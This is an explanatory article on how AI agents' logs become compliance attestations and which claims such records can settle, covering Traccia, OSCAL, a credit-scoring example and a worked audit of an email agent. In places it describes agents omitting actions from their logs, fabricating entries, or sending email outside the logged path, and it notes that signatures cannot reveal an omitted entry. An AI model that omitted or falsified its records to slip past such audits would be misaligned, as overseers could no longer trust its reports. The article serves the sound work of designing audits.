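# Machine-generated compliance evidence for AI agents and what it establishes

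## How an agent's log becomes a compliance attestation

Machine-generated compliance evidence is material that software compiles from a computer system's records and that a company presents to show it has complied with a law, standard or contract. The practice comes from cybersecurity, where cloud providers already supply some of their evidence as structured data. Vendors now offer the same service for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or a command line. The customer typically gets a file or dashboard that lists the requirements, each marked satisfied or not satisfied, with links to the log entries on which the mark is based.

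Machine-generated compliance files are in demand mainly because agents act too often for people to document their work by hand, and because laws such as the EU's 2024 AI Act require automatic logging for systems they classify as high-risk. How far a reader can trust a file depends on who recorded the events, who checked the records, what rule they checked them against, and who is responsible for the outcome.

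### The agent, its harness and its log

A language model on its own only produces text. The code around it, called the harness, sends the model its instructions, finds any tool request in the reply, runs that tool and passes the result back. It repeats this until the task ends. A record is any stored account of what an agent or system did, and a log is a record that software writes automatically as events occur. The harness usually writes the agent's log.

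*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) sets out what the log of a coding agent should contain. Kainan and Hershman both work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing code. Each session gets one log, which must have a session identifier, the name and version of the harness, and a timeline of events, each with its own identifier, kind and time. Typical events are a user's prompt, the model's chain of thought, a tool call with its arguments, the result of that call, and the agent's reply. The log may also identify the language model, with separate fields for the model that the harness requested and the model that answered, since the two can differ.

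Their example is a request to limit how often clients may call an ordering service. Between 08:51 and 09:10, three sessions produce one commit (a saved change to the code). Eighteen seconds after the process ends, software attached to the harness creates a statement about it. The statement identifies the commit, cites each session log by its digest (a short value computed from the file, which changes if the file is altered), names an accountable owner and gives the result as "completed". The owner's name is mandatory but the names of human reviewers are optional, so a statement can be valid even if nobody reviewed the change.

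The log behind such a statement may be written by the harness itself, by a program that receives the harness's events, or by a proxy on the path of the model and tool calls that records whatever passes through it. The software that holds the cryptographic key signs the statement. Those who later rely on it are a release system that refuses code without one, an auditor, a customer, and perhaps a regulator. In the JFrog design, the software signs without a person reading the logs first.

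Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the statement and that its content is unaltered (integrity). It does not show that the statement includes every relevant fact (completeness) or that it is true. Their signed wrapper does not prevent deletion either, so they want the release system to treat missing evidence as a failure. They present this as a specification and report no results from running it.

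### Statements, certificates and opinions

The vocabulary standard that auditors and certifiers share defines "attestation" as the issue of a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements (ISO/IEC, 2020). Software engineers use the word more loosely for almost any signed statement that something happened, so a JFrog-style statement can count as an attestation even if the result it records is "failed". Here the word covers both senses, so an attestation is a statement by a named party, sometimes signed by a machine, that something is so or that a requirement is met.

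A company that attests to its own product makes what ISO/IEC call a declaration, or first-party attestation. This includes work by an outside consultant who acts for the company and under its control. By the same reasoning, if a company exports a compliance file from a vendor's software that runs on the company's own settings, the file is at most a declaration by the company, even with the vendor's logo on the cover.

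A certificate is a third-party attestation, meaning that it comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. The best-known certificate in this field is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation develops or uses AI. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". IEC (2025) classes its certification as a third-party activity, and a companion standard from ISO (2025) sets requirements for the certifying bodies. An auditor may look at an agent's logs during certification, but the certificate covers the organisation, so a certified company can still run an agent that behaves badly.

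A SOC 2 examination produces a report with a licensed accountant's opinion, not a declaration or a certificate. SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) belongs to a family of reports that certified public accountants issue on the controls of companies that provide services to others, according to the *System and Organization Controls* page of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. A control is a measure meant to prevent or detect a harm, such as a required approval. The SOC 2 criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. KPMG, a large audit firm, describes the examination as identifying where controls are in place, noting deviations from their design and assessing whether they operated consistently over time. The common phrase "SOC 2 certified" is a mistake, since arc42's *SOC 2* page notes that no certificate is issued. The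 phrase also wrongly suggests that readers don't need to check what the accountant examined and which exceptions the accountant found.

A certifier or an auditor adds assurance, which is justified confidence that someone gives to others after testing a claim against evidence. Assurance has limits even when the testing is done well. ISO/IEC warn that the assurance in a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", and they deliberately leave the concept of compliance undefined in their vocabulary.

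### From event to exported report

The tools differ in detail, but they generally capture events, tie each event to a legal article or a control, run a check, record the result in a structured format and export a report. A check is a test, by software or a person, of whether a control was in place or worked. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline for agents from start to finish. Traccia is a governance platform from the Indian company Algen.AI, and the paper's example is an assistant that recommends whether to approve a loan.

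The agent's activity is captured using OpenTelemetry, an open standard by which programs emit traces of their own execution. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a proposal for verifying agents' actions while they run, notes that such tracing is for debugging and was never meant to prove authorisation or allow a replay. In Traccia, the developer adds one initialising call to the program. The call modifies the client libraries of model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic so that every request to a model produces a span, which records a timed unit of work with its start, end, status and attributes. Nested spans form a trace of the whole task.

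The initialising call sets a sampling rate, the share of traces the software keeps. By default, spans can nest at most ten levels deep. An option masks personal data before anything leaves the machine. The developer also declares the assistant's risk tier, here "high", and every later span carries that label. Traccia does not work out the tier itself.

An optional module also labels each piece of evidence with the provisions of the EU AI Act that it is supposed to support. It links log entries to the articles on record-keeping, human reviews to Article 14 on human oversight, disclosure markers to Article 50 on transparency, and incident entries to Articles 72 and 73. Other vendors sell the same kind of mapping. Arthur's *How to Automate Compliance Evidence for AI Agents* (2026) presents it as something a customer configures once, after which a filter for personal data counts towards privacy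 requirements and an access policy towards access-management requirements in every future audit. This is convenient, but it means that someone makes a legal judgement during configuration and nobody makes it again when the software runs.

Traccia then runs two kinds of checks. Some compare spending, retries, duration, error rate and the number of tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) with set limits. When a value exceeds its limit, the platform logs a violation and raises an alert. These limits have more to do with cost and reliability than with law. The other checks concern guardrails, which are filters that inspect a model's inputs or outputs. The loan assistant has two guardrails. One looks for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the assistant's instructions, and stops the request before it reaches the model. The other replaces any personal data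 it finds, such as email addresses, with a placeholder and lets the request through with a warning.

Naik and colleagues distinguish three grades of evidence that a guardrail was present. The best is an explicit annotation by the developer, followed by a signal from the model provider, for instance that a content filter ended the reply. The weakest is a keyword in a tool's error message. After each trace ends, a routine on the platform compares the agent's actions with the guardrails it detected, and flags an agent that called a model with no filter around it. This is useful because a missing filter is easy to overlook in a long list of clean results. The routine establishes only that a filter was present or that it fired. Finding out how many attacks the filter lets through would take a test with known attacks.

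At the next stage, a compliance officer reviews flagged traces and records an approval or rejection with comments, and incidents move from open to resolved. A seven-step form guides the company through the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires of some users of high-risk systems. Finally, the platform combines policy settings, run history, incidents and reviews into one file, with a cryptographic hash (a digest like those in the JFrog statement) that lets a recipient detect later changes.

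Naik and colleagues put legal conformity outside the scope of the software, but they also write that the logging ensures that the condition for Article 12 is met, which is a legal conclusion. They say the present system mostly observes and alerts, and they leave active blocking of agents' operations to future work. The loan assistant is an illustration, and they do not measure how often the platform labels a record correctly or recognises an existing guardrail.

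Marketing pages make bolder claims. hoop.dev's *How to Keep AI Audit Evidence and AI Control Attestation Secure* advertises "continuous, audit-ready proof" that human and machine activity stays within policy, and promises to cut review cycles from days to seconds. The page is good evidence of what the company sells, but it doesn't show how well the product works.

### OSCAL and a worked example

If every vendor exports files in its own format, an auditor has to learn each one. The leading candidate for a common format is OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which the US standards agency NIST developed with industry for cybersecurity. The US government uses it in FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services, and Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, publishes its basic security catalogue in it.

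OSCAL splits the paperwork of an audit into linked documents. A catalog lists controls, and a profile selects those that apply in a given context. A component definition describes how a product implements them, and a system security plan describes the system under assessment. An assessment plan sets out what someone will test, when and against which criteria, and the assessment results record the outcome. A plan of action and milestones tracks the repair of whatever failed. All of these are structured text, so a program can trace a failed test back to its control.

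The assessment results matter most here because readers take this document for the verdict. NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* page distinguishes an observation, which is a single thing seen along with its evidence, from a finding, which is a conclusion about a control based on observations and risks. An entry for attestations holds the assessor's own assertions. NIST lists human assessors and "continuous assessment tools" as possible authors, so a program may fill in every part of the document. NIST's intended readers include the officials who decide whether a system may operate.

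OSCAL's assessment plans, however, describe tasks for people to carry out and contain no policies that a machine could execute (*Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking*, 2026). Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues try to fill that gap for AI in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026). They add 16 properties to the format, including the name of a metric, a comparison operator, a threshold, the phase in which the test runs, and what should happen on failure (log it, warn, or block). Three more properties hold the reasons for a threshold. The first author founded Venturalítica, the company that maintains the paper's open-source software.

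The paper's main example is a trained credit-scoring model, not an agent, and it calls no tools and takes no actions. The model is a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) fit to the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 records of borrowers with 20 features each. It is still useful for studying automated checking because the arithmetic is short enough to redo by hand.

A compliance officer writes a policy file with five controls. A developer adds two calls to the training script, one to start collecting evidence and one to apply the policy. For each control, the software looks up the named metric in a library of 104 functions, computes it, compares the value with the threshold, and writes an observation and a finding. A failed control also produces a risk entry and an open item in the plan of action. Meanwhile, other routines record digests of the data, a list of software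 components, and details of the machine.

| Control | When it runs | Value | Passes if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance ratio | Before training | 0.429 | above 0.20 | Pass |
| Gender disparate impact | Before training | 0.818 | above 0.80 | Pass |
| Age disparate impact | Before training | 0.286 | above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy | After training | 0.795 | at least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender demographic parity difference | After training | 0.012 | below 0.10 | Pass |

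Class imbalance compares the size of the smaller outcome class with that of the larger. Disparate impact is the rate at which the worse-off group gets the favourable outcome divided by the rate for the better-off group. Demographic parity difference is the difference between the two groups' rates. The 0.80 threshold for gender comes from the Four-Fifths Rule, a 1978 guideline from US employment regulators under which a ratio below four fifths counts as a sign of discrimination.

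The age control failed by a wide margin, and in blocking mode the software would have stopped the training at that point. To reduce the gender gap, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues gave each record with group *g* and outcome *y* the weight P(g)·P(y)/P(g,y). A combination that is rarer in the data than it would be if group and outcome were unrelated gets a weight above one, and a more common combination gets a weight below one. After the reweighting, the gender difference in the model's predictions was 0.012. The correction dealt only with gender, so the age disparity remained, and the plan of action lists it as open. So far the tool had worked as one would want, since it caught a problem before the model reached anybody and kept a record of it.

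The policy requires a ratio of at least 0.80 for gender but only 0.50 for age, and the paper gives no source for the lower figure. An age ratio of 0.60 would pass this policy but would fail if the officer had applied the Four-Fifths Rule to both. The properties for justifying a threshold let readers question such choices, but the software will run a control even if its justification is poor.

### One dataset, several verdicts

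Besides the table, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues publish the group rates behind the gender control: a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. They give the ratio as 0.787, which is correct:

27.68 / 35.16 = 0.787

That is below 0.80, so on these figures the control fails. The table has 0.818 for the same control and a pass.

The first thing to settle is what "positive" means. If it means that a borrower got the favourable label, women did better than men and men are the disadvantaged group. If it means the unfavourable label, the favourable rates are the complements, 64.84% for women and 72.32% for men, and the ratio changes:

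64.84 / 72.32 = 0.897

Now the control passes comfortably, and the disadvantaged group is women.

The paper's other numbers support the second reading. A class imbalance of 0.429 in 1,000 records means 300 records have one outcome and 700 the other. The overall positive rate must lie between the rates for women and men, so it is 30%, and in the German Credit data the 300 are the bad risks. The ratio of 0.787 therefore compares how often men and women were bad risks. The Four-Fifths Rule applies to the favourable outcome, so 0.897 is the figure to test. Neither calculation yields 0.818, which may come from a subset of the data or a different grouping, but the paper does not explain it.

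Other definitions also change the verdict. The rates of 35.16% and 27.68% fail the ratio test, but they pass if measured by their difference, which the policy uses after training. The difference is 7.48 percentage points, or 0.075, which is below the limit of 0.10. It also has the practical advantage of being the same whichever label one calls positive. The comparison operator matters too. For gender, the published excerpt of the policy file has "greater than or equal to 0.8", while the table has "greater than", so a ratio of exactly 0.80 would pass only under the file.

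Cilla Ugarte and colleagues checked their output against NIST's official schema, and it passed. A schema check confirms only that the required fields are present and have the right form, so it would accept 0.787, 0.818 or 0.897 with either verdict attached. They also printed the group rates, and they argue that an auditor needs that level of detail as well as a pass/fail flag. Nobody outside could have noticed the mismatch without those two percentages, and a recipient who gets only the word "satisfied" cannot recalculate the figure.

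The same applies outside credit scoring. A policy for an agent might require approval for every payment, and someone then has to decide whether approval given an hour after the payment counts. Once a programmer has written that decision into the check, the report doesn't show it.

### What automation improves

The case for automating all this is strong, largely because the alternative is so poor. In many companies, staff collect evidence by hand in the weeks before an audit, taking screenshots, exporting a few logs and filling in a risk register. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complain that the evidence is six months old by the time an auditor asks for it. This delay is worse for agents than for ordinary software. Arthur has a commercial interest in making this argument, but it is right to point out in its sales material that an agent can change through an edited prompt, a different model or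 a new tool, often without a code release, so last quarter's test may describe a system that no longer exists.

Evidence that software collects while the system runs also takes less work to produce. In the engineering process described in *Agile V* (2026), one AI agent compiles audit documents as the work goes along. It produced six types, including a requirements specification, a test log and a risk register, with no separate documentation phase. *Agile V* estimates that such documents usually take three to five days of work per project. NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language* page states that automation with OSCAL can cut audits from months to minutes. NIST gives no measurement for this, and the claim can hold only for the parts of an audit that consist of gathering and comparing data, because an auditor who doubts whether a control makes sense still needs time to think about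 it.

An automated check can also cover every logged action instead of a sample. Suppose an agent took 10,000 actions in a quarter and ten of them lacked a required approval. An auditor who draws 25 actions at random has about one chance in forty of seeing any of the ten. A program that checks the whole log will find all ten, provided the log contains them and the program can recognise a missing approval. A screenshot is weaker evidence than even a small sample because it shows one setting at one moment, which the person under audit usually chose.

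Another advantage of a coded check is that anyone with the data and the policy file can rerun it. The discrepancy over gender came to light because the calculation was explicit. A manual review in which an assessor wrote "no significant bias found" after a meeting would have left nothing to recompute.

### Five inferences

Suppose a bank exports an evidence package for a loan assistant like the one in *Traccia*. Every control is marked "satisfied" and the signature is valid. A business partner reads the package and concludes that the assistant is safe to use. To get from the events to that conclusion, the partner makes five inferences, each of which relies on the ones before it.

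1. **The record is true and complete.** The events in the log happened as it describes them, and no relevant event is missing, whether through sampling, a crash, a tool call outside the harness or somebody's deletion.
2. **The record passes the check.** The software read the right entries, computed the quantity that the policy names and compared it correctly with the threshold. The unexplained 0.818 is a doubt of this sort.
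3. **The check has the right content and scope.** It tests what the requirement is about, and it covers the systems, data, actions and period (together, the scope) for which the bank makes its claim. The choice between 0.787 and 0.897 belongs here, and so does the lower bar for age.
4. **Passing amounts to legal compliance.** Whoever mapped the check to an article of law read that article correctly, and the authorities and courts with the power to decide would agree.
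5. **Compliance makes harm unlikely.** An assistant that meets the legal requirements will in fact seldom wrong an applicant, leak personal data or take some damaging action that the drafters of the law did not foresee.

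## Which claims about an agent its records can settle

To test the word "satisfied" in the bank's package, let alone the word "safe", a reader has to know what would count against it. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, make this a precondition of any audit. They call a claim about an agent auditable if its author specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

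- the policy, with its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
- the rule that turns those records into a verdict

An agent's records cannot settle the claim "Our agent is safe", because the claim specifies no policy that an action could violate, and no period, records or rule for judging it. The company could dismiss any embarrassing log entry by saying it had meant something else by "safe". Fixing the terms before examining the records prevents this, as well as less obvious adjustments. In the credit-scoring example, anyone who defined "positive" after seeing both gender ratios would have been choosing the result.

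The idea comes from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Under it, an accountant asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Zhao and colleagues borrow that structure but leave out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, so they don't present their verdicts as professional opinions.

### Three verdicts

For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, the possible verdicts are:

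- **Contradicted**, if the records establish that an authentic in-scope action violated the policy. When the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should hold it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported**, if there is evidence that the records captured every in-scope action, and each of those actions conforms.
- **Undecidable** in every other case, and the auditor then names the missing record.

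A compliance dashboard that offers only "satisfied" and "not satisfied" can't show that a claim is undecidable from the records. Its designers must have decided how to handle such cases, and a reader can't tell from the dashboard what they chose.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to six claims that companies commonly make. Several need a second writer, a party outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same events.

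| Claim | What would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Identifiers in the run record for the model, tool definitions and controls, matched to the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | A match, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action must reach | An action that bypassed every recorded path |
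| A person approves every external transmission | A user-approved grant that covers each action and its details and was valid at the time | What the approver understood; legal responsibility |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy text in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
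| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excess privilege | Named versions, results for each data source against a trivial baseline, and a rerun | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

A vendor could support a claim about evaluation with a single accurate figure, and a buyer could still learn very little from it. CatchBench, the group's own benchmark, includes 1,187 agent configurations from six sources and scores methods for spotting agents with more privilege than their task needs. One set of rules has a pooled F1 of 0.654 (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it), while flagging every configuration gets 0.601. By source, the rules' F1 ranges from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of the six sources they do slightly worse than flagging everything.

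### One month of emails

The main example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* is an invented teaching case, and no agent was run. In the example, a firm has a document agent that is allowed to read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

That sentence doesn't specify a policy version, a period, a record or who writes the record, so Zhao and colleagues rewrite it as an auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email must fall within a grant, a permission from an authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. The agent writes one log, and the authorization server keeps another of its grants.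 Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, which records each delivery and computes the attachment's hash itself.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. P-7 would not apply if the agent pasted confidential text into the body of an email with no attachment. One approval may also cover several documents for the same recipient. A customer who heard the original claim would want to know about both differences.

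Suppose first that the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It lets the agent send email to any domain, although the task involves one outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but it contains no emails, so the auditor can't settle the claim about March.

The auditor has all three records for email tx-19, sent on 4 March. The server logged at 10:02:11 that the user Alvarez approved a grant for this recipient and this attachment. The agent's entry, from 10:02:14, refers to that grant. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with a matching hash. The three records were written separately, their details agree, and they show that approval came before sending, so this email met P-7. They don't establish whether the other emails sent in March did.

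On 6 March the agent sent tx-23, with an attachment, to the external address press@example.net. The agent's log records a confirmation by Alvarez in the chat interface but lists no grant. The gateway confirms the delivery and the hash. The server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that fits. The email therefore violated P-7, which contradicts the claim for the whole month. The firm's original sentence might still be true, since Alvarez apparently did click to approve the email. The violation of P-7 does not show that Alvarez didn't intend to send it.

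The agent's log also shows no grant for another email, tx-31, and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records. The server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be wrong, and the email is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. Otherwise, a firm could avoid bad findings by losing the files that would support them.

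In the last situation, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained (each entry contains a hash of the one before), and every signature verifies. The log lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, but the auditor can't call it a violation by the agent without knowing who sent it. If the gateway's log recorded which program sent each email, it would show whether the agent sent this one.

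### A click and a grant

The press email violated P-7 because a click in the agent's interface is not a grant. When a chat window shows "Send this?" and Alvarez presses a button, the agent's own interface writes the log line for the click. That line establishes only that the interface logged an event under the user's account. It could look exactly the same if the window displayed one file and the agent sent another.

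In OAuth, a widely used framework by which people let one program act for them at another, a separate authorization server issues the permission, or grant. The server can send the person a request through a channel the agent does not control, such as a notification on their phone. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorization, and that the confirmation has to be bound to a grant from the server. Engineers at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta wrote the proposal, and a working group of the IETF, which develops internet standards, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Such drafts create no legal duty, so only the firm's policy requires a grant for every external email with an attachment.

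The grant also has to be specific. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. A grant that said only "may send email" would have covered the press email. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines a standard format for narrower permissions. In its example, the server asks the user to consent to a specific transfer of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A".

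EU payment rules from 2018 took the same approach. Under the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the code a customer uses to approve a payment is specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it. One code may cover a batch of payments. When Malta's central bank asked how this applied to a file with thousands of payees, the European Banking Authority replied in *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* that the code must be linked to every payee, so adding, deleting or altering a single account number invalidates it. P-7's batch grants follow similar logic. But while a payment provider should refuse a payment whose code doesn't match, the firm's gateway delivered the press email despite the mismatch, which an auditor then had to find. Zhao and colleagues advise the firm to have the gateway check the grant before delivery.

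An auditor also has to obtain the server's log. According to the Internet-Draft *OAuth Authorization Evidence* (2026), authorization servers record a user's consent internally but do not typically pass that information to the services that receive the agent's requests.

### Same records, different histories

Zhao and colleagues prove that even a better analysis of the agent's own log could not have found the extra email. They define a world as one possible history of the month together with the records it leaves. A rule reads certain records and returns a verdict. It is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

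In one case, an agent sends emails *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant, and logs both. In a second case, it also sends *c*, which has no grant, and leaves *c* out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict on the claim that every email had a valid grant. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

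The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works, so a more capable model reading the same log would do no better. The auditor needs a record that differs between the two worlds, such as the gateway's. Even that record shows only that *c* went out. To establish a violation, the auditor also needs the complete grant log.

Three corollaries apply the argument to the kinds of evidence that agents usually leave. The first concerns coverage. If every history could gain a violating action without changing the independent records, no sound rule ever returns "supported". The second concerns approvals. If only the agent's side recorded that a person approved an email, or if the independent record omits the recipient, there is a twin world with the same records where nobody approved that email to that recipient. The third concerns signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the entries that the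 agent submits. These all still verify when the agent never submitted the entry for *c*, so they cannot justify "supported" either. Kainan and Hershman made the same point about their own signed statements. Stronger cryptography on the same entries would not help, because it would also verify without the missing entry.

A claim about every action is therefore much easier to refute than to support. Suppose the gateway delivered 400 attachments for the agent in March. If the auditor can show that one of them lacks a grant, the claim is false, regardless of the other 399. If 399 have matching grants and the auditor can't tell whether the last one does, the claim stays undecidable. If all 400 have matching grants, the auditor still needs evidence that no email bypassed the gateway.

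Refuting a claim also takes more work when the violation is the absence of something, such as a permission. The press email counts against the firm only because the grant log is complete, so the auditor has to establish that it is. A policy that banned all emails to the press would be easier to enforce, because the delivery record would be enough once the auditor knew that the agent sent the email.

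The proof sets a strict standard because it requires a sound rule, meaning one that is never wrong. Accountants use a lower standard and give opinions with reasonable rather than absolute confidence. An auditor with good evidence that a harness drops one entry in a million might accept a log that the proof leaves undecidable, but that evidence has to come from outside the log.

### How well the assumptions hold

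The model behind the proofs assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may omit an action but never record one that did not happen. It also assumes that independent writers are accurate and outside that team's control, and that an approval under a signed-in account comes from the account's holder. The email case raises doubts about all of these assumptions.

If the agent's side can invent entries, the finding about the press email becomes weaker. The gateway shows that the message left the agent's account, but according to the paper, people may share that account. Only the agent's own log entry ties the email to the agent. If that entry could be false, a colleague might have sent the message, and the verdict would become "undecidable", as it was for the extra email. Invention is plausible, since an experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite planted fabricated entries in agents' records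 as well as removing real ones. The negative results still hold, because a sound rule cannot support more claims when more histories are possible.

Much depends on the assumption that second writers are accurate. For tx-31, everyone knew that the server had lost an hour of grants. If nobody had noticed the loss, the auditor would have assumed the log was complete and reported a violation that may never have occurred. A second writer's log therefore needs its own evidence of completeness, such as an unbroken run of serial numbers, and somebody has to check that evidence.

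Whether a log is independent depends on who makes the claim it is used to check. Other teams in the same firm own the gateway and the authorization server and export their logs for the auditor. Those teams are independent of the people who run the agent, which is enough for an internal audit. But the firm as a whole makes the claim "a person approves every external email", perhaps to a client. For the client, the audited party is the whole firm, and all three logs come from inside it. Zhao and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they advise the firm to lodge a checkpoint of the agent's log with another party. The same precaution would make sense for the other two logs.

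Someone with a stolen password or access to an unlocked laptop can use another person's account. The server's log would then record the correct account but attribute the activity to the wrong person.

### One missing field

Missing fields can do as much damage as the missing entries discussed so far. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, examines what an audit needs before it can reach a defensible verdict on a single action and identifies five dimensions, one for each part of the verdict.

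| Dimension | Auditor's question | A log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It has the sent email but not the earlier version that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for prior approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that made the call but not the one that delegated the task |
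| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | It sits in a database table that staff can edit |

Nian and colleagues' result on policy checkability is that a policy is undecidable from a log if some field it requires appears in none of the entries for the relevant steps. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and they admit that it "is not a deep result". But its practical consequence is large, because a missing field affects every policy that needs it, and recording more events doesn't compensate. If a company has ten policies, four of which concern who receives an email, and its log has no recipient field, at most six are decidable, however many entries the log holds.

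The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, for example, lists the minimum that an audit event must record: the agent, the user it acts for, the tool or resource, the action requested and the decision, the time with a correlation identifier, the risk state, and any later revocation. The list doesn't include the recipient or any attachment, so a firm could meet the minimum and still be unable to test P-7. Later analysis can't restore a missing field if the surviving material holds no trace of it, and signing a file doesn't show that nobody altered it before it was signed.

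The theorem is best read as applying only to fields without which the log can prove neither compliance nor violation. Suppose a policy allows emails only to approved recipients and only after a manager consents. If the log shows a recipient who is not on the approved list, the email broke the policy, even if the log has no field for consent. Read literally, the definition by Nian and colleagues makes this case undecidable because a required field is absent. The later rule for contradicting a claim works better here, since one proven violation is enough whatever else is missing.

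Recording the necessary fields seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a firewall built by members of the group. It intercepts each tool call before it runs, applies policies and writes a signed record with the full arguments. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes seconds to respond. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These small tests of the group's own tool are good evidence that detailed logging adds little delay, but weaker evidence of how many attacks the firewall would stop in practice.

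### Rules that no log schema can decide

The policies discussed above are structural, such as "this tool requires prior approval", and a program can check them against named fields. Many rules that matter to the public are about meaning, such as Nian and colleagues' example that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer.

A log may contain the full text of every email and still not settle whether the agent kept a rule against sending identifying information. Whether "the dentist in the village who sued her landlord" identifies someone depends on what the recipient already knows, which the sender's records don't contain. A developer could add a field called "contains identifying information", but it would record the judgement of whichever person or program filled it in. If a language model reads the emails and flags none, the records support the claim that it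 flagged none, but they don't establish how often it is right. Nian and colleagues leave open which rules of this kind a program could decide, and how many additional fields that would require.

Privacy researchers faced the same difficulty long before AI agents existed. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) translates privacy law into logic, including clauses of HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. Some clauses depend on a person's beliefs, which software generally can't determine, so the method leaves these as terms with no fixed interpretation. The remaining clauses often have objective criteria that software can apply. This suggests that a program checking an agent's records should decide the clauses it can, clearly mark the rest as undecided, and pass them to a person.

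A careful definition can sometimes make it possible to check from records whether someone followed a rule that seems to depend on a state of mind. HIPAA, for example, requires hospital employees to use medical information only for certain purposes, such as treatment. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defines purpose through planning. It uses a modified Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choosing actions step by step, to state when a sequence of actions is only for a given purpose and when it is not, and it derives an auditing algorithm from that definition. This is progress, but the result depends on a model of what a sensible plan for treatment looks like. A hospital and a patient who disagree about that model could reach different verdicts, so a compliance claim has to state the model along with the policy.

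Approval records have a similar limit. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that trace data alone cannot show whether a human override was substantive or only a formality.

### Objections and an untested method

Some critics think the logging required by Article 12 of the EU AI Act already suffices. Zhao and colleagues reply that the article does not say which records, by which writers, would settle a given claim. Other critics want a person to approve each action individually. Zhao and colleagues answer that constant prompts may invite automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes, and that a batch with fixed contents remains checkable. They are right that a batch is checkable, but they offer no data on the bias, and someone who approves forty attachments at once may not read them any more carefully than someone who approves them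 one by one.

Nian and colleagues consider a more serious objection, that blocking bad actions matters more than auditing them later. If the gateway had refused every email without a grant, the press email would never have left the firm. They respond that an allowed action still needs a trace and that the blocking software can produce the record while it works. In the email case, a gateway that enforces P-7 prevents the violation, and its log is also the best available evidence for the claim, as long as no email can bypass the gateway.

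Detailed records also create a privacy risk, because a second log of every email is another place personal data can leak from. Zhao and colleagues propose keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limiting access and retention. That is reasonable, but it makes the choice of rule harder to revise, because answering a later question may require a field the firm did not keep.

The largest gap is empirical, since Zhao and colleagues say they did not test the method. They propose an experiment that would plant known violations in a set of complete records, then delete fields, entries or the whole independent log, and re-sign a trimmed agent log so that it still verifies. The experimenters would count correct verdicts, correct findings of "undecidable" and false accusations, and would time each check. *Auditable Agents* likewise reports no complete audit of a deployed system. The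 proofs hold under their assumptions without any experiment, but they do not show how often companies' current claims about their agents would be undecidable, or whether two auditors using the same worksheet would agree.

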